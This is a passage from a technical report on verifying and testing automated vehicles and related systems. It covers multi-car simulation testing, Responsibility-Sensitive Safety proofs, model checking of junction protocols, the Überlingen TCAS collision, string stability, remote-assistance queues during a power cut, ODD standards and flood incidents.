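Only one car in the Michigan simulation runs the software under test, so the simulation cannot reproduce a standoff between two such cars in a narrow street. Tests with one such car can also miss collisions. In an example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), an automated car avoids a scripted car, but when both cars are automated they collide, even though their starting points and destinations are unchanged.

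The scripted car keeps to its path, so the automated car only has to find a way around it. When both cars are automated, each may choose a new path that would have been safe if the other had not also changed course.

Cavaleri and colleagues developed EVITA, a program that searches for such cases. It begins with ten random scenarios. Each specifies the timing of any traffic lights and the starting positions, speeds and destinations of several cars, which all run the same driving software. EVITA simulates the scenarios, keeps the most useful ones, and alters and combines them to make new ones.

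It favours scenarios that have few cars and many interactions, and whose interactions differ from those it has already seen. An interaction occurs when a car changes its planned path, probably because of another car, a traffic light or a road sign. Using few cars helps engineers work out why something went wrong.

The researchers compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier program that also lets several automated cars react to each other. DoppelTest searches directly for collisions and traffic violations, so it can keep finding the same problem. In tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, EVITA found 53 collisions, of which 14 were distinct, and DoppelTest found 30, of which 4 were distinct.

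Two collisions count as distinct if they differ in where the cars hit, their relative speed or the angle between them, so 14 distinct collisions could come from fewer than 14 faults. It is also unclear why EVITA did better on Apollo. The researchers argue that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions, and their tests of another driving program on highways and suburban roads support this. But on Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA and still found fewer kinds of collision.

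The Apollo tests used a single city map with two junctions and two to five cars. EVITA does not simulate pedestrians, and because all the cars ran the same software, the tests did not cover encounters between different companies' robotaxis. Because EVITA deliberately searches for dangerous situations, its 53 collisions cannot show how often cars would collide in ordinary traffic. The invented company can use them to support a hazard claim but not a rate claim.

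Even for the hazard claim, the company would need to add a check for deadlocks, preferably including cases where an ambulance is waiting behind the stopped cars. EVITA recorded collisions, speeding, and failures to obey traffic lights and stop signs, so it would not have recorded a failure if two robotaxis gave way to each other until the simulation ended. *Drivora* (2026), which describes another way to test several cars running the same software, does count a deadlock as a failure.

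### Proving that a car keeps a safe distance

A simulation covers only the situations it runs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose a set of rules for such proofs, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company.

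RSS expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. Its aim is for a car never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by other road users. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a freeway cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case it speeds up at a rate a during that time, so it travels

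v_r ρ + ½aρ²

and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, which takes a further distance of

(v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).

Meanwhile, the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max and stops after v_f²/(2b_max). RSS assumes that b_max is greater than b_min. The gap is then smallest either at the beginning or once both cars have stopped, so the cars will not touch if the initial gap is more than

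d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

If this comes out negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 7. The front car can brake at up to 8. In the worst case, the rear car travels about 7 metres before it brakes and 14.8 metres while braking, while the front car travels 11.2 metres, so the safe gap is about 10.5 metres.

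This argument covers one emergency, but repeating it can cover a whole journey. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must respond within the time ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that it will not hit the car in front during that time. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before moving off. Either way, it is back in a safe position and the argument can start again. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates the limit that each one puts on its acceleration and obeys the strictest.

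### What the proof assumes

The calculation assumes that the front car does not reverse and cannot brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. A car that hits a stationary truck can stop much more suddenly than that. To be safe even if the front car stopped instantly, the rear car would need a gap of about 22 metres at 30 miles per hour. At 65 miles per hour, it would need about 79 metres instead of the 27 required under the braking assumption, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such limits, because the limits determine how much risk a car may take to keep traffic moving.

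The proof also depends on what the car can sense. The response time begins when the front car brakes, so it includes the time the car behind takes to notice. If a lost detection adds 0.6 seconds, as happened on average in the lidar tests, the safe gap at 30 miles per hour grows from 10.5 metres to about 22. A car that kept only the shorter gap could then crash even though it followed the rule. If it never detects the car in front, it can't calculate a gap.

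Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any object. Suppose each system misses something important in one hour out of 32,000. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, which is the paper's safety target. By the zero-event bound, about 96,000 hours without a miss would be enough to establish that miss rate for each system. They give a figure of about 100,000 hours, compared with the billion needed to test the target directly.

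This saving disappears if the same conditions affect both systems. If 1% of one system's misses occur in the same hour as a miss by the other, perhaps because of heavy spray, the two fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, roughly 300 times more often than the target allows.

A good proof states its assumptions about the sensors. *ScenicProver* (2025) does this for an automatic emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The software uses the middle of the three readings, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the result is accurate whatever the third sensor reads. A computer-checked proof then covers the filter that limits the throttle. If the radar or the laser is outside its specification, the guarantee of an accurate distance no longer applies.

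*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for machines controlled by software, reports that proofs often rest on incomplete assumptions about sensing and perception. Engineers can fill the gap with statistical limits on the errors they have measured, but these limits have to reflect how the errors vary. Perception error often depends on the state of the system, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. For example, a distance estimate might be accurate to half a metre at close range and much worse at 80 metres.

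Finally, a proof that cars will not collide doesn't show that they will get anywhere. Two robotaxis stopped face to face in a narrow street, at a safe distance, satisfy the rule for as long as they stay there. To support its claim about emergency vehicles, the invented company would also have to prove that one of the robotaxis eventually moves.

### Testing again after every update

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of the planning software resets the count of test miles. A simulation is far easier to repeat than a road trial, although the Michigan laps still took about 936 hours (39 days) to run. A company that releases new software every few weeks needs more computers or a way to choose the most important tests. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) addresses how to select and order tests for updates sent over a network.

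Every failure the company finds should become a permanent test, and preferably a group of tests, because a repair that works for only one position of the bus could pass a test that repeats the original case. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method for identifying the interaction that caused a single failure. A language model helps suggest variations, and the program runs them to check that the same cause is still present. For the school-bus fault, the variations might change the number of waiting cars, the width of the road and when the stop arm comes out.

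Old tests may still miss a new kind of behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one version's crash rate almost perfectly. The next version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. The earlier version didn't cause this confusion, so the simulator may not model it and may show no crash. After an update, engineers therefore need to look for manoeuvres the earlier version never made and check how people respond to them before relying on the simulated result.

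Regulators may not want to approve every update themselves. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that the UN regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's own processes, including testing, control of changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim of the proposal is to avoid re-approving model updates. This could work if the manufacturer repeats the right tests, but the school-bus fault shows how hard it is to choose them.

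## What must a model of the protocols cover?

Two robotaxis that stop face to face in a narrow street may both be running faultless driving software. They stay there because their protocol makes each give way to the other. The invented company therefore needs a model of its protocols as well as its software. It has to cover:

- who yields to whom, including when both arrive at once
- which messages cars, people and control centres send, and what the recipient does with each
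- what happens if a message arrives late, gets lost or contradicts another
- how control passes between a car and a person, and how each can tell who has it
- what every car does when a service they all depend on fails

A model of the protocols can leave out details such as tyre grip, which doesn't affect whether two cars wait for each other forever. Engineers can reduce each car to a few states, such as waiting and crossing. The model may then be small enough for a computer to examine completely.

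### Two cars at a junction

Suppose the company gives its cars a rule for junctions without traffic lights. Each car announces its arrival by radio, then checks whether it has received an announcement from another car. If it has, it waits until the other car has passed; otherwise it goes.

When cars A and B meet, each car sends and then checks, which makes four events. These can happen in six different orders, and a model checker tries them all.

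| Order of events | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sends, A checks, B sends, B checks | Goes | Waits, then goes |
| A sends, B sends, A checks, B checks | Waits | Waits |
| A sends, B sends, B checks, A checks | Waits | Waits |
| B sends, A sends, A checks, B checks | Waits | Waits |
| B sends, A sends, B checks, A checks | Waits | Waits |
| B sends, B checks, A sends, A checks | Waits, then goes | Goes |

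In four of the six orders, the cars deadlock, meaning each waits for the other to pass and neither ever does. The model checker lists the events that led to the deadlock, so engineers can see what went wrong.

A field trial could easily miss this deadlock, because it happens only if the cars arrive almost simultaneously. Suppose each car checks for messages a thousandth of a second after sending its own, and two cars that meet arrive at random moments within the same ten seconds. They will deadlock about once in 5,000 meetings. A trial with 1,225 meetings, as in the narrow-street example, has a 78% chance of ending without a deadlock. The full fleet, with about 2,500 meetings a day, would deadlock about once every two days.

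The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of cars. Ten cars at one junction could announce themselves and check for others in about 2.4 million billion different orders. But many orders lead to the same situation, and a model checker examines each situation only once. Before anyone moves, each car has either not announced itself, announced itself but not checked, decided to go, or decided to wait. Ten cars can therefore be in at most 4^10, or about a million, situations, which a computer can handle.

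The company could remove the deadlock with a tie-break, for example by letting the car with the lower registration number go first. That works as long as every message arrives. If engineers allow the model to lose messages, the checker finds a worse failure, in which both cars go. Car A announces its arrival, but the message is lost. A receives no message and goes. B arrives a moment later, also receives no message and goes too, so only the cars' sensors and brakes can prevent a crash.

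The company could instead require a car to receive permission before it goes, but then a lost permission would leave it waiting forever. No rule that relies on messages alone can solve this, because a car that receives no messages cannot tell an empty junction from a broken radio. Engineers therefore have to check that a rule both prevents two cars from crossing at once and lets every car eventually cross. Such a rule will probably need the cameras as well as the radio.

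The model may also need to include chance. The two robotaxis in the narrow street kept moving forward at the same time because they always waited for the same length of time. If each picks one of ten waiting times at random, they will pick the same one about once in 10 tries, and will do so three times in a row about once in 1,000.

### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

Aircraft have had protocols of this kind for decades. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a device on airliners that tracks the radio signals of nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the device, the two devices coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

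On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS II. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute. They were flying at about 36,000 feet, under the control of a centre in Zurich.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
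| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began instructing the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not hear it |
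| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either safeguard, TCAS or the controller's instruction, would probably have prevented the collision by itself. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not descended too in response to TCAS.

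The rules did not state clearly enough whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when their instructions conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement, although TCAS could protect both aircraft only if both crews obeyed it.

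A very small model could have exposed this conflict. When the rules are ambiguous, the model has to allow the Tupolev's crew to obey either instruction. If both crews obey TCAS, one aircraft climbs and the other descends, but if the Tupolev's crew obey the controller while the Boeing's crew obey TCAS, both aircraft descend. The model can show that the rules permit the second case without an estimate of how likely it is.

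The model would also need to include messages that never arrive. The controller did not hear the Boeing crew's report. He was working alone at two workstations, and another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency at the time. An automatic link that could have sent the TCAS instructions to the ground was not in use. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but technicians there had switched off the direct lines for maintenance.

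### A missing reversal

TCAS II could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what was instructed. Over Überlingen, a reversal would have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down. Both aircraft had version 7.0, which allowed a reversal only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the direction of the reversal. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which could make pilots lose trust in the system. But the Tupolev and the Boeing stayed less than 100 feet apart as they descended, so TCAS II did not reverse its instructions.

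*TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a EUROCONTROL briefing for pilots, lists the same weakness as a contributory factor in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports that researchers found eight other cases in Europe over five years.

Engineers knew about the problem before the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) dates its discovery to 2000, and the BFU notes that a correction existed before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the collision with that correction, TCAS reversed its instructions in time to prevent the crash, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed.

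Version 7.1 contains a later form of the correction. *Separation Anxiety* (Rosenkrans, 2009) explains that if one aircraft descends despite an instruction to climb, TCAS immediately reverses the instructions to both crews. Finding a hazard in a model does not protect anyone until the correction is installed in aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the European Aviation Safety Agency later proposed that existing aircraft should have the new version by December 2015, 15 years after the discovery.

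Version 7.1 also changed a message that pilots had misunderstood. In the older version, "adjust vertical speed, adjust" was meant to make crews climb or descend more slowly, but some changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. This error cannot occur in a model where every message has its intended effect as soon as it arrives.

### What flight tests could have shown

Flight tests can show that two TCAS units exchange signals, that their instructions are complementary and that a prepared crew can follow them. But they would have been very unlikely to reveal the missing reversal by chance. EUROCONTROL found two such events in recordings covering 3.4 million flight hours. At that rate, a 5,000-hour test programme would have had about a one in 340 chance of including one.

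Even so, the danger was too large to accept. EUROCONTROL estimated that the reversal problem and the misunderstood message would together cause one collision every seven and a half years. That rate, 9.8 per billion flight hours, is nearly ten times the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours that airliners commonly have to meet.

Engineers could have staged the event by keeping the aircraft a safe distance apart, feeding false altitudes to the devices and asking one crew to disobey TCAS. The test would have confirmed the fault, but they would have had to suspect it first. It would also have shown little about what a surprised crew does at night when a controller and TCAS give conflicting instructions, because test pilots know what is coming.

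Simulation lets researchers test far more encounters than they could with real aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) explains that the old reversal logic rested partly on assumptions and engineering judgement, which experience in service had called into question. To test the new logic, the researchers simulated more than eight million encounters between pairs of aircraft, based on recorded flights in American airspace, including encounters in which one pilot ignores TCAS. If each encounter lasted a minute, two real aircraft would need about 15 years of continuous flying to reproduce them all.

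ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, relies even more heavily on models. Its engineers describe how aircraft move and how pilots respond as a set of probabilities, and assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary alarms. A computer then works out the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation and stores it in a table. This table replaces hand-written rules, and it will be wrong if the probabilities are wrong.

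Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues instead used a computer-checked proof to analyse an early version of ACAS X. They established the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice would keep two aircraft apart, as long as the aircraft moved as assumed. When they compared the result with the table, they found situations in which its advice did not meet their safety conditions. The proof does not cover a crew that does the opposite of what it assumes.

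### Rows of cars

Cars can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each adjusts its speed to the one in front. When a car slows down, the car behind reacts slightly late, after the gap has shrunk, so it may have to slow down more than the first car did. A row of cars is string stable if a change in speed gets smaller as it passes from car to car, and unstable if the change gets larger.

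Suppose each follower amplifies a change in speed by 10%. If the leader slows by 2 metres per second, the second follower slows by 2.4, which looks harmless in a test with three cars. The tenth follower slows by

2 × 1.1^10 ≈ 5.2 metres per second.

The twentieth would slow by about 13.5, so if the row is travelling at 30 miles per hour, it has to stop.

A model can predict this from the rule that each car follows. A simple cruise control might set its acceleration to

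a = p(g − hv) + q(u − v)

where g is the gap to the car in front, u is that car's speed and v is its own. The desired gap is h seconds of driving, and p and q determine how strongly the car corrects errors in gap and speed. If the car responds without delay, the row is string stable when

ph² + 2qh ≥ 2.

With p = 0.2, q = 0.4 and a gap of one second, the left side is only 1, and each car amplifies by nearly 11% any swings in speed that repeat about every 21 seconds. Lengthening the gap to 1.75 seconds is just enough to make the row stable. But the longer gap also means fewer cars fit on the road, so a developer may be reluctant to use it.

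George Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. They fitted an equation to how each model followed a single car and calculated that all seven would be string unstable, meaning that a change in speed would grow as it passed back along a row of cars. To check the calculation for one model, they drove a row of identical cars. A drop of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 miles per hour, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged.

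A small trial is a good way to measure how one car follows another. The invented company will seldom see ten of its 50 cars in a row, but it can use those measurements to calculate what a long row would do, then confirm the result on a closed track. It should do so before 1,000 cars begin collecting passengers from the same stadium.

### Handing control to a person

When a car hands control to a person, the software needs to register the handover and the person needs to know it has happened. If the software has registered the person as the driver but the person thinks the automation is still driving, nobody is in control. An attentive safety driver can make this mistake too, so it is a different problem from the loss of attention that contributed to the death in Tempe.

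*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* describes how to turn such mistakes into tests, and applies the method to a prototype self-driving vehicle. In one example, the automation has switched off but the dashboard display is slow to show it, so the safety driver expects the car to slow itself for a roundabout and brakes too late. Engineers can test for this hazard by delaying the display as the vehicle approaches a roundabout. The vehicle passes if the driver still realises that she has to brake.

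To find these hazards before building anything, engineers can chart the steps that the person and the machine take. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, put the person and the machine in separate lanes and draw an arrow wherever information or control passes between them. For each arrow, they ask how the exchange could fail. The machine's output might be wrong, change too often, fail to show how uncertain it is or become unreliable in unusual conditions. The person might ignore it, or rely on it for something its designers never intended. They then trace the causes and effects of each failure.

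Their example is a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the assistant proposes where to fit it in. If its recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller gains nothing from it. After several such cases, she may start to ignore the assistant even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. Testing only the accuracy of the recommendations would not reveal either problem.

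In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a query from the car about the bus's signals. The same chart could have raised useful questions about this case. It would have one arrow from the car to the agent for the query and another back for the answer.

For the first arrow, engineers would ask whether the agent can see the bus's lights and stop arm clearly, and how old the pictures are. For the second, they would ask what the car does if its own cameras contradict the answer, or if the bus puts out its stop arm while the answer is on its way. If an answer takes eight seconds to arrive, an accurate "No" could be out of date before the car acts on it. The company could require the car to check the signals again before moving, and to stay where it is if the check and the answer conflict. This would mean more waiting and more requests for the agents.

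### When a shared service fails

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the power cut. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut itself, and does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited.

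The city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. As officials urged people to keep the streets clear for emergency crews, Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request may have been sensible by itself, but many cars making them at once caused problems, much as the three cars near Burlingame entered the same work zone together.

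A simple model of the queue shows how this can happen. Suppose that during a power cut, each of the invented company's 1,000 cars needs two minutes of remote assistance after every ten minutes of driving. The company has 40 assistants, twice as many as in the earlier example. Together they can help 20 cars a minute, so each car gets its turn once every

1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 minutes.

Out of every 50 minutes, a car spends ten driving, 38 waiting for an assistant and two receiving help, so about 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

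Suppose the same power cut had happened during the trial, when the company had 12 assistants for its 50 cars. On average, only about eight of the assistants would have been busy, and a car would have waited about three seconds for help. The company could have concluded that its cars cope well with power cuts.

The difference comes from the staffing ratio. The trial had one assistant for about every four cars, and the full service has one for every 25. With 240 assistants, the same ratio as in the trial, the 1,000 cars would hardly wait. If the trial had used only two assistants, its 50 cars would have spent 40 minutes of every 50 at a standstill, just like the full fleet. The company could have discovered the problem early, without blocking any streets, by giving two assistants a realistic stream of simulated requests.

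Even without hiring more people, the queue would largely disappear if each car needed help less than once in 48 minutes of driving. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. But a car that asks less often may make mistakes that an assistant would have prevented, so Waymo has to test the cars' decisions at dark junctions again.

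The queue model is also too favourable to the company, because it assumes that stopped cars do not affect the rest. 800 stationary cars would cause traffic jams, and cars caught in them might need help too. The order to pull over could fail as well. A power cut may disable part of the mobile network, so some cars may never receive the order. Others may receive it but need an assistant to find a safe place to park, and would have to join the same queue. To support its claim that its cars do not obstruct emergency vehicles, the company has to include both cases in the model and give its cars a way to clear the road without help.

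## What must a model of the operating context cover?

The invented company's queue for remote assistance formed because a power cut put out the traffic lights. Engineers who model only the driving software and the protocols have no reason to simulate a power cut, because the electricity grid is part of neither. They also need to model the city, because it creates the situations that the cars and protocols have to handle.

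| Part of the context | What the model should include |
| --- | --- |
| Road layout | Lanes, junctions, ramps, slopes and the low points where water collects |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks, closures and street events, and how long each lasts before the company's map shows it |
| Weather | Rain, fog, ice and low sun, and effects that outlast them, such as standing water |
| Traffic density | Numbers of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians by street and hour |
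| Human behaviour | Speeding, inattention, crossing away from crosswalks, and habits that people form around robotaxis |
| Other automated fleets | How many cars they have, how they yield, and which networks they share with the company |
| Communications and power | Places with a weak signal, and services that fail together |
| Police, road crews and schools | Hand signals, cone layouts, school-bus routines and the hours when children leave |

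These parts depend on one another. A storm can flood a street, slow the traffic and bring down the mobile network within the same hour. Suppose storms and network failures each take up 1% of the year. If the two are unrelated, they coincide for less than an hour a year. If half of the network failures happen during storms, they coincide for about 44 hours. A model that samples the weather and network failures independently would then leave out nearly all of the hours in which a car caught in a storm cannot call for help.

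### Local practices

A police officer can change the rules of a road without changing anything on the map. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains the traffic break, which a Waymo car failed to respect on Interstate 280. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to let a crew clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but stayed behind the patrol car. Engineers who have never heard of them will leave them out of the model, so the simulated car will never have to respond to one.

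Officers directing traffic by hand are familiar but easy to model badly. One of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. A model that treats the officer as a kind of traffic light would miss that she can walk behind a truck, or change her mind when the car can no longer see her.

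### What the ODD standards include

ISO 34503 is the current international standard for describing an operational design domain (ISO, 2023). It sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery consists of things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and temporary road structures. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The developer states which conditions the domain includes, which it excludes and which it allows only in certain circumstances. The boundaries have to be objective, such as "rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour" rather than "light rain".

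The British standards body BSI had published its own classification in 2020, which helped to shape the ISO standard. *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) turned BSI's document into a guide to applying the ISO standard, with more examples and explanation of how to write the statements. It also added attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the system must work. It acknowledges that no practical ODD description will cover everything in the target domain, which is why the vehicle needs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

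The standard does not cover basic test procedures or requirements for monitoring whether the conditions still hold. It treats the behaviour of road users as part of a test scenario, which is described separately. Its contents list has a heading for connectivity, but none for the electricity supply, remote assistance, the practices of police, road crews and schools, or how often each condition occurs. The format is extensible, so a company can add some of this itself. These limits are reasonable for a standard that describes where a system is designed to work, but a company with a complete ODD description still has most of its context model to build.

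### Flooded streets in May 2026

Even a clearly written ODD limit can be hard to enforce, as Waymo found with floods. In late April 2026 an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo suspended service there and by late May had halted it in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

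In its recall filing with NHTSA, dated 6 May, Waymo described a defect that concerned only "higher speed roadways". The interim remedy of 20 April, which restricted where the cars could drive, also concerned only those roads. Waymo had not finished the permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report.

A month after the interim remedy, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was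 deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Waymo said that one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed.

A restriction on higher-speed roads would not have kept the car out of the car park. The car was trying to reach safety at the time, so a model of emergency stops has to include whether the stopping place floods. For the bridge, the model would need the depth of water in each lane, because a single value for the whole road would hide the important difference between lanes.

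If the invented company's cars stopped at all standing water, they would block streets during storms, when ambulances may need them most. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Those drivers may, however, have taken a risk that a robotaxi should not take.

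Suppose ten storms a year flood streets in the company's city, and a warning arrives in time for eight. Weather restrictions can keep the cars away from those eight floods, but the cars will still encounter the other two, with the same software. The model therefore needs to include late warnings and how often they occur.

### Why the model needs frequencies

A complete list of conditions is enough to look for hazards, but a rate claim also requires the share of driving that takes place in each condition. Suppose the invented company's cars have 500 harmful events per million miles in work zones and 1 per million miles everywhere else. If work zones make up a share w of the miles, the overall rate per million miles is

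500w + 1 × (1 − w).

| Share of miles in work zones | Overall events per million miles | Share of events in work zones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | None |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 72% |

A trial that avoids work zones measures a rate of 1. If the city then starts replacing its water mains and the full fleet has to drive through the work zones, the rate could rise to 3.5 with the same cars and software. The trial's figure would still be correct for the streets where the cars drove during the trial.

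Sending the trial cars through work zones in their natural proportion helps little. If work zones make up 0.1% of the miles driven, a million-mile trial includes only 1,000 miles of them. On average, half an event would occur in those miles, so there is a 61% chance of seeing none. If none occur, the upper bound on the event rate in work zones is 3,000 per million miles, six times the true rate.

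Measuring the two quantities separately makes more sense. The company can estimate the share of miles from its planned routes and the city's roadworks permits, and measure the event rate on a closed track and in simulation. An error in the share still affects the overall rate. If the permits omit emergency repairs and the true share is 0.2%, the overall rate is 2.0, not 1.5.

The shares can also change during the trial or soon after it ends. A 200-day trial held mostly in winter may miss the busiest months for roadworks, and an annual average would hide seasonal differences. The company should calculate the rate for the worst month as well as for the year.

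### Joining several operating conditions

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) combines several operating conditions with faults in the car. The simulated car is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection or on the road between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), and whether it is braking for a hazard. It spends a random time in one state and then moves to another. Popov and colleagues estimated the rates of these moves from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads, at speeds of up to 50 miles per hour.

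Accidents can happen only in the four braking states. When a hazard appears, the perception system detects it on time, detects it late or misses it. The driving policy, which includes the planner and the safety monitors that check it, can then respond wrongly. A hazard can also disappear without any response, for example if the car ahead speeds up. An accident counts as serious if the car is in a fast state and minor if it is in a slow one. Either kind ends the run.

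Each braking state has its own failure probabilities, so the model can represent a car whose perception works well on open roads but poorly at intersections. The chance of an accident over a long period depends on these probabilities and on how much time the car spends in each state. When every state had the same perception fault, serious accidents came mainly from fast driving between intersections. Popov and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets these results should first improve perception on those stretches.

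They then compared faults in perception with faults in the driving policy over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving.

| Faults in the model | Chance of a serious accident | Chance of a minor accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception initially overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| The policy fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 in the presence of a hazard | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

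Popov and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 12 to 17. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy. However, they compare a probability per hazard with a rate over time, so the comparison does not show that a fault in the policy is generally worse than a fault in perception.

When the researchers combined the two kinds of fault, late detection made very little difference, even if the policy was far more likely to fail after it, because they assumed that late detection was rare. If late detection makes the policy 100 times more likely to fail but happens for only one hazard in 10,000, it adds only about 1% to the accidents. But if heavy rain makes perception late for one hazard in 100, late detection roughly doubles them. Popov and colleagues consider even their worse assumption, one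 hazard in 1,000, likely to be very optimistic.

The frequencies in the model also look wrong. If its policy failure rate is per hour, like its other rates, a car that spent all 9,100 hours braking for hazards would have about a 9% chance of an accident. The reported total of just over 3% implies that the simulated car brakes for hazards about a third of the time. The researchers count only decelerations of at least 2 metres per second squared as braking, and real cars do not brake that hard for a third of a journey.

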